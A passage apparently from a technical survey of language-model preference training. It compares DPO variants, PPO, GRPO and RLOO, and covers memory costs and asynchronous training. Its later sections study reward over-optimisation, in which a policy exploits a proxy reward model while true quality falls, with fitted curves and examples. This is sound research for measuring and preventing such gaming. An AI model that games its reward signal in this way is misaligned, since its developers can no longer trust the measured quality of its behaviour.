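Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses a different weakness, DPO's response to preferences that look certain. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and ordinary RLHF both maximise the log-odds of an answer being preferred. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.3% therefore counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. If every label favours A over B, the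 optimal score difference is infinite, and the optimal policy never gives B, whatever the KL coefficient. Small samples often look this certain. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labels will all favour A 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

A separate reward model gives some protection, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, because in practice it underfits and never reaches infinite differences. IPO builds the limit into the loss instead:

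loss = (gap − 1/(2β))²

Here the gap is log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)), the same quantity that DPO multiplies by β. The table shows the gap that each loss favours at β = 0.1, for one pair with many labels and a policy that can fit it exactly:

| Share of labels favouring A | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
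| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

IPO also doesn't assume that every answer has a single hidden score. This lets it handle circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, according to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). But most datasets have one label per pair, so IPO sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) reports that the loss therefore pushes nearly equal answers too far apart and separates answers with a large real difference too little.

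Bounding the gap does not prevent likelihood displacement. In the example above, the log-probabilities fell by 2 and 7, so the gap is exactly 5 and IPO's loss is zero. Training on that pair would stop with the preferred answer at 14% of its old probability. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in their experiments with IPO.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs, only a label that says whether a single answer is good or bad, such as a user's thumbs up or down. *MR-Align* (2025) describes the loss function, which compares an answer's implied reward with a baseline and counts the difference as a gain or a loss. Good answers should rise above the baseline and bad ones fall below it, and the developer can weight the two kinds differently if one is much more common. With a baseline of 0, a good answer whose log-probability has fallen by 2 counts as a loss even if a bad answer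 has fallen further. This looks like a remedy for displacement, but Razin and colleagues left KTO for future work. *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of pairwise methods, and concludes that no single loss function is best in every setting.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model. DPO rewards a change in probability, which need not leave the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability rises from −30 to −25 while the rejected answer's falls from −10 to −12. The gap is 7 in the right direction, yet the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected answer. SimPO scores the answer's current probability instead, averaged over its length, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out:

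reward = (β / number of tokens) × log π(y|x)

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. A 20-token answer with a total of −20 averages −1 per token. A 100-token answer with a total of −80 averages −0.8, so it gets the higher reward despite its much lower total. SimPO also subtracts a fixed margin from the difference between the two rewards, so the loss becomes small only when the preferred answer's reward is well above the other's.

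*SimPO* (2024) reports consistent gains over earlier methods without exploiting answer length. The memory saving is less clear, because a developer can compute DPO's reference probabilities in advance, though standard implementations don't. Without a reference model, the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The loss still depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, so both answers can become less likely too.

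### Labelling fresh answers during training

A fixed dataset becomes less relevant as the policy changes, and often another model wrote its answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, kept the DPO loss but collected new comparisons during training. At every step, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a larger language model judges them in both orders, and the policy is updated on the new pair. Because only the data changes, the method also works with the IPO and SLiC losses.

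They used Google's PaLM 2, with its smallest version as the policy and its large version as the judge. On summaries, the win rate of ordinary DPO over the supervised model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while that of online DPO kept rising. The researchers then picked the best checkpoint of each, so the late drop does not decide the comparison, and asked people to rate the answers:

| Method and task | Online better | Tie | Fixed data better |
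|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| IPO, summaries | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71% | 27% | 2% |

The size of the advantage varies little with the loss, which suggests that the data matter more than the loss. However, humans labelled the fixed datasets, while a large model provided fresh labels at every step of the online versions, so the table cannot separate the effect of newer answers from that of better or more plentiful labels. A live judge also lets a developer change the goal by changing the prompt. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter summaries, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the quality stayed above that of the supervised model.

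Iterative DPO is a compromise that collects new data in rounds. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, a person or a model labels them, and DPO trains on them before the next batch. Usually the policy from one round becomes the reference model for the next. The penalty in round three therefore measures distance from the round-two policy, so mistakes from earlier rounds become part of the baseline.

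Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how wrong labels affect this process by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the new answers, and the researchers flipped a share of the labels at random. The figures are win rates over the supervised model, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge:

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
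|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop from 61.5% to 59.7% could be due to chance. The evidence of a decline is stronger on prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset. With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate there fell from 57.4% in round two to 51.1% in round three, which removed most of the benefit of training. This looks like over-optimisation, which can occur in DPO even without a separate reward model.

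As a remedy, Fu and Xue use a weighted average of all the earlier policies' parameters as the next reference model. This raised the round-three win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% when 10% of labels were flipped and from 63.9% to 70.8% when none were, so the method does more than protect against added noise. The experiment covers only one small model, and the "clean" labels come from a reward model that makes errors itself.

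### DPO against PPO

In their first experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier itself. No method could have beaten those PPO runs if they had reached their optimum, so they must have fallen short of it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that PPO is hard to run than that its objective is flawed.

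On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 made the same comparison and chose DPO's 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% with one that also asked it to consider conciseness. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO beat them 26% of the time. The policies had at most 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform its base model, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead.

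Later studies with more carefully tuned PPO reversed the result. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) found PPO ahead on every task tested, from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) found a smaller advantage for PPO, up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data mattered more than the algorithm, improving instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

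Experiments comparing PPO with DPO change several things at once. Besides using a different loss, PPO trains on new answers generated during training and learns from a reward model that can score any number of them. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers with one label for each pair. A gap in their results could come from the loss, the freshness of the data or the quality of the reward signal, and identifying the cause requires experiments that vary one of these while holding the other two fixed.

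Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that training on answers from the current policy gave better results than training on a fixed dataset at the same KL divergence. The gap remained when they changed the type of loss and when they used larger policies. Policies trained on the fixed dataset were better at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones.

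The most useful evidence about the loss comes from *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), which compared DPO with GRPO, a PPO-like algorithm, using fresh answers and the same rewards for both. The two algorithms performed similarly on mathematics with verifiable rewards and on general instructions, and both did much better than DPO trained on fixed data. DPO also did about as well when the copy of the policy that writes the answers was updated only at intervals. Training may therefore get most of the benefit of fresh data without generating new answers at every step.

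Fresh answers are of limited use if the signal is poor. Guo and colleagues also asked people to choose between summaries from four policies. Online DPO won 58% of these comparisons, DPO on fixed data 7%, RLHF 6% and reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3%, and the rest were ties. Both reinforcement learning methods trained on fresh answers, yet neither did better than DPO on fixed data. Their reward models had learned from older answers, while online DPO used a large model to judge each new pair directly. Lee and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they used an AI judge without a reward model in between. The four policies were also trained with different losses, so Guo and colleagues' comparison supports signal quality as the explanation but cannot prove it.

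Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments support the same conclusion. The choice of reward model changed the policy's average score by several points, while the good PPO runs ended with scores close to the DPO version's.

Developers of open models often use both kinds of training. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu 3 (2024) with a length-normalised version of DPO, on data that included the model's own answers, and then used PPO with verifiable rewards. It also trained its OLMo 3 reasoning models (2025) with DPO before reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In the OLMo 3 DPO pairs, the preferred answers came from a much stronger model than the rejected ones. The pairs are off-policy, but they have the clear contrast that Razin and colleagues recommend, and DPO can use it without generating text during training.

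## Cutting the cost of the reinforcement learning stage

DPO on a fixed dataset avoids most of the computation that reinforcement learning requires, but training on fresh answers from the current policy usually gives better results. Generating those answers takes time, and PPO also keeps four large models in memory. Developers reduce the time and memory needed by dropping the value model, training a small number of added parameters instead of the full network, and generating new answers while the policy trains on earlier ones.

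### Where the memory goes

A parameter needs far more memory if training changes it. In a common setup, a frozen parameter takes 2 bytes and a trained one takes 16: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser uses to size each update. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 16 GB when frozen and 128 GB in training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, list the four models that PPO may hold at once. It trains two of them, the policy and the value model:

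| Method | Policy | Value model | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 128 GB | 128 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB | 288 GB |
| Reinforcement learning without a value model | 128 GB | | 16 GB | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| DPO | 128 GB | | 16 GB | | 144 GB |

Removing the value model saves 128 GB. DPO also removes the reward model, but this saves only another 16 GB because the reward model is frozen.

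The totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that training stores for each token) and the cache that a model keeps of earlier text while it writes. Both grow with the length and number of answers. A model with Llama 3 8B's design needs about 0.13 MB of cache per token, so writing 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each at the same time takes about 13 GB of cache.

### Why generating answers takes so long

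Training can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but generation has to produce them one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step the GPU reads the whole model from memory, whether it is writing one answer or a hundred. An H100 GPU reads about 3.35 TB per second, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs at least 4.8 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. Answers written together share each read, but Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AReaL* that dividing a batch among more GPUs leaves fewer answers on each, so beyond some point extra GPUs barely speed up generation.

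Answers also differ in length, and in ordinary synchronous training the update can't start until the longest one is finished. The presentation of *AReaL* gives an example in which most answers take 10 minutes and one takes two hours. If eight GPUs each write one answer, seven sit idle for 110 minutes, and the eight GPUs together do useful work only 20% of the time.

The choice of software also affects generation speed. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared a popular training library with vLLM, a library built for generation. With a 7-billion-parameter model and answers of 128 tokens, vLLM was 12 times as fast. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy to write short summaries, though, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one, so it is worth timing both before deciding what to speed up.

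Lower numerical precision also speeds up generation. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated answers to mathematics and coding problems with 8-bit numbers in all but the first three layers, and kept the updates in 16-bit. The generating and training programs then give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The model also sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and these can differ between the two programs. The team removed that part of the mismatch by recording which subnetworks each token used during generation and using the same ones in training.

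### Replacing the value model with other answers

PPO compares each reward with the expected reward, which it estimates with a value model. The average reward of several answers to the same prompt can replace that estimate without a second trained network.

The starting point is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Ahmadian and colleagues apply it to the answer as a whole, because the reward model scores only finished answers. Each update follows

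(R − b) × gradient of log π(y|x)

where R is the reward minus the KL penalty and b is a baseline. Suppose all rewards lie between 10 and 12. With b = 0, every update pushes its own answer up, including the poor ones. With b = 11, good answers become more likely and poor ones less likely. The baseline makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average direction unchanged, provided that it does not depend on the answer it is judging.

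REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) satisfies that condition by comparing each reward with the average of the others:

advantage = R − average reward of the other answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

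Take four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The group average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

| Reward | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.60 |

Including an answer's own reward in the average has little effect. It shrinks every advantage by the same factor, here from 4 to 3 for the best answer, and a higher learning rate would undo this. GRPO's division matters more. If all four rewards were ten times as large, the RLOO advantages would be too, while GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping and applies each answer's advantage to all of that answer's tokens.

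Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards protect against ruinous updates, which are mostly not a problem for language models. In games, an agent often begins with random behaviour, and a bad update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their experiments, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off did no harm. The reward also rose as they relied less on the value model's predictions and more on the finished answer's reward.

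In one study, the simplest policy-gradient method tested beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. That method, as defined in the study, can still learn a baseline for each partial answer, so these gains don't measure the effect of removing the value model. RLOO removes the value model, and it also beat PPO on every model and dataset tested. But this advantage may not be general. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy to write summaries and found that PPO did better than RLOO when both used only answers freshly generated by the current policy.

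### What a group average loses

If an answer is good for 400 tokens and then contains an error, a good value model lowers its estimate of the reward at the error, and the update makes the tokens responsible less likely. RLOO and GRPO give all the tokens the same advantage, so the 400 good ones become less likely as well. Other answers that begin the same way and avoid the error can correct this, but that takes more samples. Since real value models are often inaccurate, especially early in training, doing without one may do little harm in practice.

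A group also provides no training signal when all its rewards are equal. If 16 attempts at a coding problem all fail the unit tests, every advantage is 0. PPO would still get a signal if its value model had predicted a higher reward. Chang and colleagues discard such groups in two of their training stages. Preference training has the opposite problem, because a reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, even to responses that don't differ meaningfully in quality.

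GRPO's division makes that difficulty worse. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 produce the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. Nearly equal scores slowed learning in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so the division can help when the reward model ranks answers correctly, but it does harm when the small differences are noise. Chang and colleagues calculate that a lone success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.75, whether its reward is 1.0 or 0.1 higher than the failures' reward. In a group with eight successes, each gets 0.97.

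They tested this while training the model to search the web, using two runs that differed only in the division. The run without the division solved more held-out problems at every comparison, scoring between 55.8 and 64.8, while the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7. That stage did not use a preference reward model, but such a model's scores are also noisy, so the finding probably applies there too.

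Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty separately, without this division. If a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the division makes the reward ten times as large relative to the penalty, which has the same effect as cutting the penalty's coefficient, β, to a tenth. The policy can therefore move furthest on the prompts where the reward model gives the answers the most similar scores.

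The original GRPO loss also introduces a length bias because it averages over the tokens of each answer, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages long bad answers less strongly per token than short ones. Dividing each answer's total loss by the same fixed number, instead of by the answer's length, removes this bias. Any preference for length in the reward model is a separate problem and needs its own correction.

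### Training a small add-on

Without a value model, the policy accounts for 128 of the remaining 160 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the original network and training small matrices that modify it. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,000 entries. Rank-16 adapters for all the main weight matrices of Llama 3 8B contain about 42 million parameters and take 0.7 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

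The reference model also needs no separate copy, because switching the adapter off restores it. The total falls to about 33 GB: 16 for the shared network, 0.7 for the adapter and 16 for the reward model. Activations still take memory. The saving in time is much smaller, because generation still has to read the whole network at every token.

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce et al., 2023) found that LoRA reduced PPO's memory use below that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and improved results on four public benchmarks. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reported that LoRA adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even at rank 1. It suggests this is because the reward for each answer carries very little information, so a small adapter can hold what the policy learns. These experiments used verifiable rewards, and a close match on accuracy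 does not rule out differences in tone or safety. A team can compare the two methods on its own data with one short run of each.

### Generating and learning at the same time

Asynchronous training gives generation and learning separate GPUs and runs them together. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' version, the policy writes one batch of answers while it trains on the batch before. Every update therefore uses answers from a policy that is one step old. They used online DPO, with a reward model as the judge:

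| Task | Policy | Time, relative to synchronous training | Synchronous result | Asynchronous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, win rate against human-written answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | Rho 1B | 59% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The paper calls the chat run 38% faster and the mathematics run 68% faster, but the savings are almost the same. The chat run took 38% less time, while the mathematics run's 68% increase in speed cut its time by about 40%. Overlapping the two phases can at most halve the time, since a run still takes as long as its slower phase. The synchronous chat run also left GPUs idle in turn, and the researchers acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably have outperformed their setup.

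To test how old the answers used in training can be, researchers had the policy write between 1 and 64 batches before learning from any of them. With 64 batches, the last update uses answers from a policy 63 updates old. With PPO, two batches worked about as well as one, but more batches lowered the win rate as judged by a gold reward model. The runs still followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so older answers seemed to slow the policy's progress without changing its direction.

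Online DPO was the most robust to old answers and the only method that learned reasonably well at 64 batches. Larger policies were also more robust, while larger reward models made no difference. Fine-tuning on the better of two answers was not as robust, so the researchers suspected that the robustness comes from the contrast between good and bad answers.

Asynchronous training can still leave one set of GPUs idle. If generation is slower, the training GPUs can use the spare time to make several updates on each batch. If training is slower, the generation GPUs can generate four answers per prompt, and the policy can train on the best and worst. On summaries, four answers per prompt gave the same win rate as synchronous training in less than half the time. Both changes moved the policy further from the reference model, which increased the risk of over-optimisation.

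### Tolerating older answers

With one-step overlap, training still waits for the longest answer in each batch. AReaL, a system from Tsinghua University, Ant Group and HKUST, removes that wait by having its workers generate answers continuously and starting an update as soon as enough answers have arrived. When new weights are ready, the workers pause, recompute their caches and continue the unfinished answers with the new policy, so a single answer can contain text from several versions of the policy. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, in which each worker finishes its current small batch before loading new weights.

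AReaL limits staleness by capping how many answers the workers may start. After i updates of B answers each, with a maximum lag of η, the workers may have started at most (i + η + 1) × B answers in total. Setting η to 0 makes the system synchronous. With 512 answers per update, 10 updates completed and a maximum lag of 4, the limit is 7,680. Training has already used 5,120 of these, so up to 2,560 can be in progress or waiting.

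Ordinary PPO clipping works badly on answers generated by an older policy. Suppose the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.30. With ε at 0.2, the ratio of 1.5 is already above the clipping limit of 1.2, so the objective no longer rewards raising the token's probability, even if its advantage is positive. Fu and colleagues instead measure the clipping range from the policy just before the update, so the probability can rise to 0.36 before clipping applies. They then multiply the token's term in the objective by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, because the older policy generated this token less often than the current one would.

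With the same number of GPUs, AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems, and its final results were as good or better. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and learned from answers up to 4 updates old for code and 8 for mathematics. All the rewards came from unit tests or known solutions, so the experiments don't show that a policy can learn safely from answers this old when a reward model supplies the scores.

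Later work explains why very old answers cause trouble. Training can correct for the age of a whole answer by weighting it by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Small changes in each token's probability multiply, so if each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.5% more likely, the weight is 147. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few answers with large weights can dominate an update. Its method tracks the effective sample size, commonly calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only 8.5. The method lowers the learning rate when this number falls, and the paper reports stable training on answers up to 128 steps old.

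Discarding old answers is another option, but older answers tend to come from harder problems. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of the answers that finished before an update were correct, compared with 55.6% of those that were one update old. The older answers were also 47% longer at the median, since long answers are more likely to be unfinished when new weights arrive. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in accuracy fell below 0.6 percentage points. However, the researchers measured difficulty by the pass rate itself, which may have removed part of the gap automatically. The comparison also doesn't measure what the policy learns from the answers.

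A strict age limit would therefore tend to remove answers to hard problems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time an answer waits in the queue from the updates made while the model is writing it. Its filter fully penalises waiting, but adjusts the penalty for updates during writing according to how much the policy has changed. On mathematics, this gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its time savings.

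GRPO has an extra source of delay because it can't calculate an advantage until the whole group's rewards are in. As *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the finished answers grow stale while they wait for the slowest one. Teams that want no staleness can use the method in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), which overlaps generation and training within a step while still drawing every answer from the current policy. For preference training, Noukhovitch and colleagues' chat experiment directly supports a lag of one update. A team that wants a longer lag would need to test it with its own reward model.

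### Whether more training compute pays

Cheaper training lets a developer train for longer, but how much that helps depends on the reward. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou and colleagues found that RLHF gained less from extra compute than pretraining does. Sampling more answers per prompt helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Larger reward models brought modest gains, and larger policies benefited less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same. These results predate most of the reward models and training methods in use in 2026, so they show that gains from extra compute can be limited but don't reliably predict how much current methods would gain.

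Khatri and colleagues (2025) found more regular returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which introduced a recipe called ScaleRL. Using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they fitted curves of this form:

score = starting score + possible gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, four times C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain and ten times gives 91%. Many design choices, including how to normalise advantages, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Others changed the ceiling, so the method that performs best in a short test may not perform best in a long run. The fitted curves predicted the later results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run.

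ScaleRL trained on problems with verifiable rewards, which stay accurate however much the policy changes. A learned reward model can become less accurate as the policy changes. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, training with a learned reward model stopped raising test scores partway through, while training with programs that check responses continued to raise them. For preference training, the money saved by a faster run may therefore be better spent on fresh labels or a second reward model than on more training steps.

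### Preference training in Rufus-Air

Rufus-Air puts preference training last, after supervised fine-tuning and six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, code, instruction-following and tool use. Chang and colleagues put it there because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and a short final stage gives the policy less time to exploit it. The model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active per token.

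The stage uses GRPO with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Each batch has 768 prompts with five answers to each. A linear penalty lowers the reward of over-long answers, but only when that reward is positive. The team released the model after 29 iterations, or about 111,000 answers at one batch per iteration. Training ran on eight machines with eight GPUs each, plus one machine for the reward model. Supervised fine-tuning used 64 such machines for 13 days.

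| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench, instruction-following | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an old version of GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The drop on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30. Performance on Seal-0, a test of web search, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. The likely cause is either preference training, which was the only stage between the two measurements, or measurement noise, though the paper does not attribute the drop to any single stage. Even after its large gain in creative writing, the model still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air, which is built from the same pretrained network and scored 60.3.

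The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. The team used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF and ignored the dataset's human labels. Before they filtered out faulty examples, training on it noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model scored the answers unreliably, and scientific reasoning got worse. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use also failed because the reward model could not detect whether an answer met the requirements.

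## Measuring and predicting over-optimisation

A short final stage of preference training, like the one in Rufus-Air, gives the policy little time to exploit its reward model, but stopping too early misses real improvement. The proxy reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because it usually keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. Measuring it on new prompts does not help, because an over-optimised policy earns higher proxy rewards there too, even when its answers are no longer getting better. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF course contrasts this with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones by the same measure.

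Finding the turning point requires a second score besides the proxy's. Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy trained on their gold model's labels, and tracked the gold score throughout. They shifted and scaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the gold scores had a variance of 1.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of samples grew:

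| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The highest proxy score can only rise as more candidate answers are added. The gold score of the answer with the highest proxy score fluctuates on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls.

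### Two curves and their peaks

The average gold gain follows a different curve for each way of optimising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the two curves are:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to measured scores, and this β is not the KL coefficient of the earlier sections. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning.

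| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain is back to 0 | α / β | exp(α/β) |

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. By the usual formula for best-of-n, this takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At d = 5, or 25 nats, the gain is zero. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. The gain then declines more gently than for best-of-n. At twice the peak distance, it is always 61% of its maximum, while the best-of-n gain is zero.

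Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold close to the starting policy. The researchers still kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

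A team can estimate both coefficients from two early measurements, but the predicted peak is sensitive to measurement error and to the choice of formula. Suppose the gold gain is 0.8 at 1 nat and 1.2 at 4 nats. Dividing each gain by d gives 0.8 and 0.6, so the best-of-n formula has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and predicts a peak at 6.25 nats. A second measurement 5% higher would move the predicted peak to about 8 nats. The reinforcement learning formula, fitted to the original two measurements, puts the peak at 35 nats. A team therefore needs to know which formula applies, and should keep measuring the gold score as it approaches the predicted peak.

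### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, 75% of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, however high the proxy goes. Noise of this kind lowers α but cannot make the gold reward fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

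Larger reward models are more robust to over-optimisation. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 90,000 comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Even a small drop in β has a large effect. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

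More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covered only two sizes, which is too few to establish a rule.

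KL divergences from different methods are not comparable. Best-of-n changes the policy's output only locally, and its divergence grows with log n. PPO builds each update on the previous one, so its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL in these experiments. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

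If a team covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that the gold gain will rise by βd log k. This extra gain has no limit as k increases, so the formula must fail for very short stages. The researchers did not test this prediction.

### The same decline without a reward model

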